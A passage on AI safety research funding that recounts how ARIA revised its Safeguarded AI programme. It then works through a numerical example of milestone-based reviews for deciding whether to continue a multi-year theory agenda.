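The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to revise a large programme of this kind. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. It aimed to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA (2024) split the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications, and began with a £3.5 million funding call for the tools.

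ARIA funded the machine learning area in stages. Up to five teams got three and a half months of support to write full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. ARIA (2025) then invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to run the whole area.

ARIA cancelled its £18 million Safeguarded AI competition shortly before the deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. When he told a colleague that he thought it more likely than not that no bid would win, the colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" AI models have written a series of proofs since then, which makes his forecast of their abilities look reasonable.

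ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools, which Nora Ammann, who took over as director, still describes as long-horizon bets. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, she writes that ARIA also changed direction because governments had become less likely to agree in time to require such guarantees. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for applications in areas such as energy. It let the existing projects finish and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. Its new cybersecurity teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build.

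ARIA stopped because it expected other people to do the work anyway, which can be a good reason to end even an agenda that is going well. A lack of results wasn't the reason, since the machine learning team didn't exist yet. Paying for proposals first made the change fairly cheap, though the bidders lost their time. The decision seems to have come more from a conversation than from a rule. That made it quick, but it also means outsiders can't tell what evidence would have led ARIA to go ahead.

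### A worked example: five years of theory

Suppose a team wants £1 million a year for five years to develop a mathematical theory of goals in neural networks. The team hopes that by the end it will be able to find hidden goals in unfamiliar models more reliably than simple existing methods can. The funder gives this a 20% chance. It values success as much as £40 million of ordinary safety research, after allowing for the possibility that the method won't work on much more capable systems.

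Before the work starts, the team estimates its chance of meeting each milestone if it is on course to reach the goal, and a sceptic estimates the team's chance if it isn't. An outside judge, who doesn't collaborate with the team and gets the same fee whatever the verdict, decides whether the team has met each milestone.

| Year | Milestone | Chance if the agenda will reach its goal | Chance if it won't |
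|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two outside mathematicians apply the team's definition to 20 toy cases and get the same answers | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | The team proves a theorem whose assumptions hold in a small trained network | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | It predicts how five small networks will behave in new situations better than a simple method does | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4 | It finds the planted goal in at least three of five larger models, without being told what to look for | 0.70 | 0.10 |

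Missing the first milestone multiplies the odds of reaching the goal by $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, which lowers the chance from 20% to 11%. If the team had claimed a 95% chance of meeting it, the same miss would have lowered the chance to 3%, so there is a price for overpromising. (The calculation treats the milestones as independent. They probably wouldn't be, and a run of hits or misses should then count for somewhat less.)

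The funder and the team agree to hold a review if the chance of success falls below 10%. That is the break-even point after one year, when finishing would cost another £4 million and success would be worth £40 million. With these numbers, no single miss triggers a review, but any two in the first three years do, as does missing both of the last two.

Closing an agenda automatically when this trigger is met would often be a mistake. An agenda that would reach its goal would have about a 26% chance of triggering a review at some point, compared with 88% for one that wouldn't. The review should therefore compare the expected value of continuing with the cost of the remaining years.

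| Milestones missed so far | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected value | Cost of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 6.7% | £2.7m | £3m |
| Years 2 and 3 | 6.3% | £2.5m | £2m |
| Years 3 and 4 | 7.3% | £2.9m | £1m |

An agenda that misses its first two milestones is not quite worth finishing. One that misses its last two has almost the same chance of success but only a year left to fund, so the funder should probably let it finish. The calculation excludes the £4 million already spent. The table slightly understates the case for continuing because it leaves out the funder's option to stop later. In bandit models, the same option lowers the probability of success at which stopping is best.

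The reviewers would also check whether the team had done the planned work, because a missed milestone is weaker evidence against the theory if, for example, two of the team's four researchers left in the first year. They would ask whether AI systems had brought the deadline closer or made the work unnecessary. If the decision was still close, the funder could offer six more months and one test that both the team and the sceptic accept, and end the funding if the judge decides the team has failed it.
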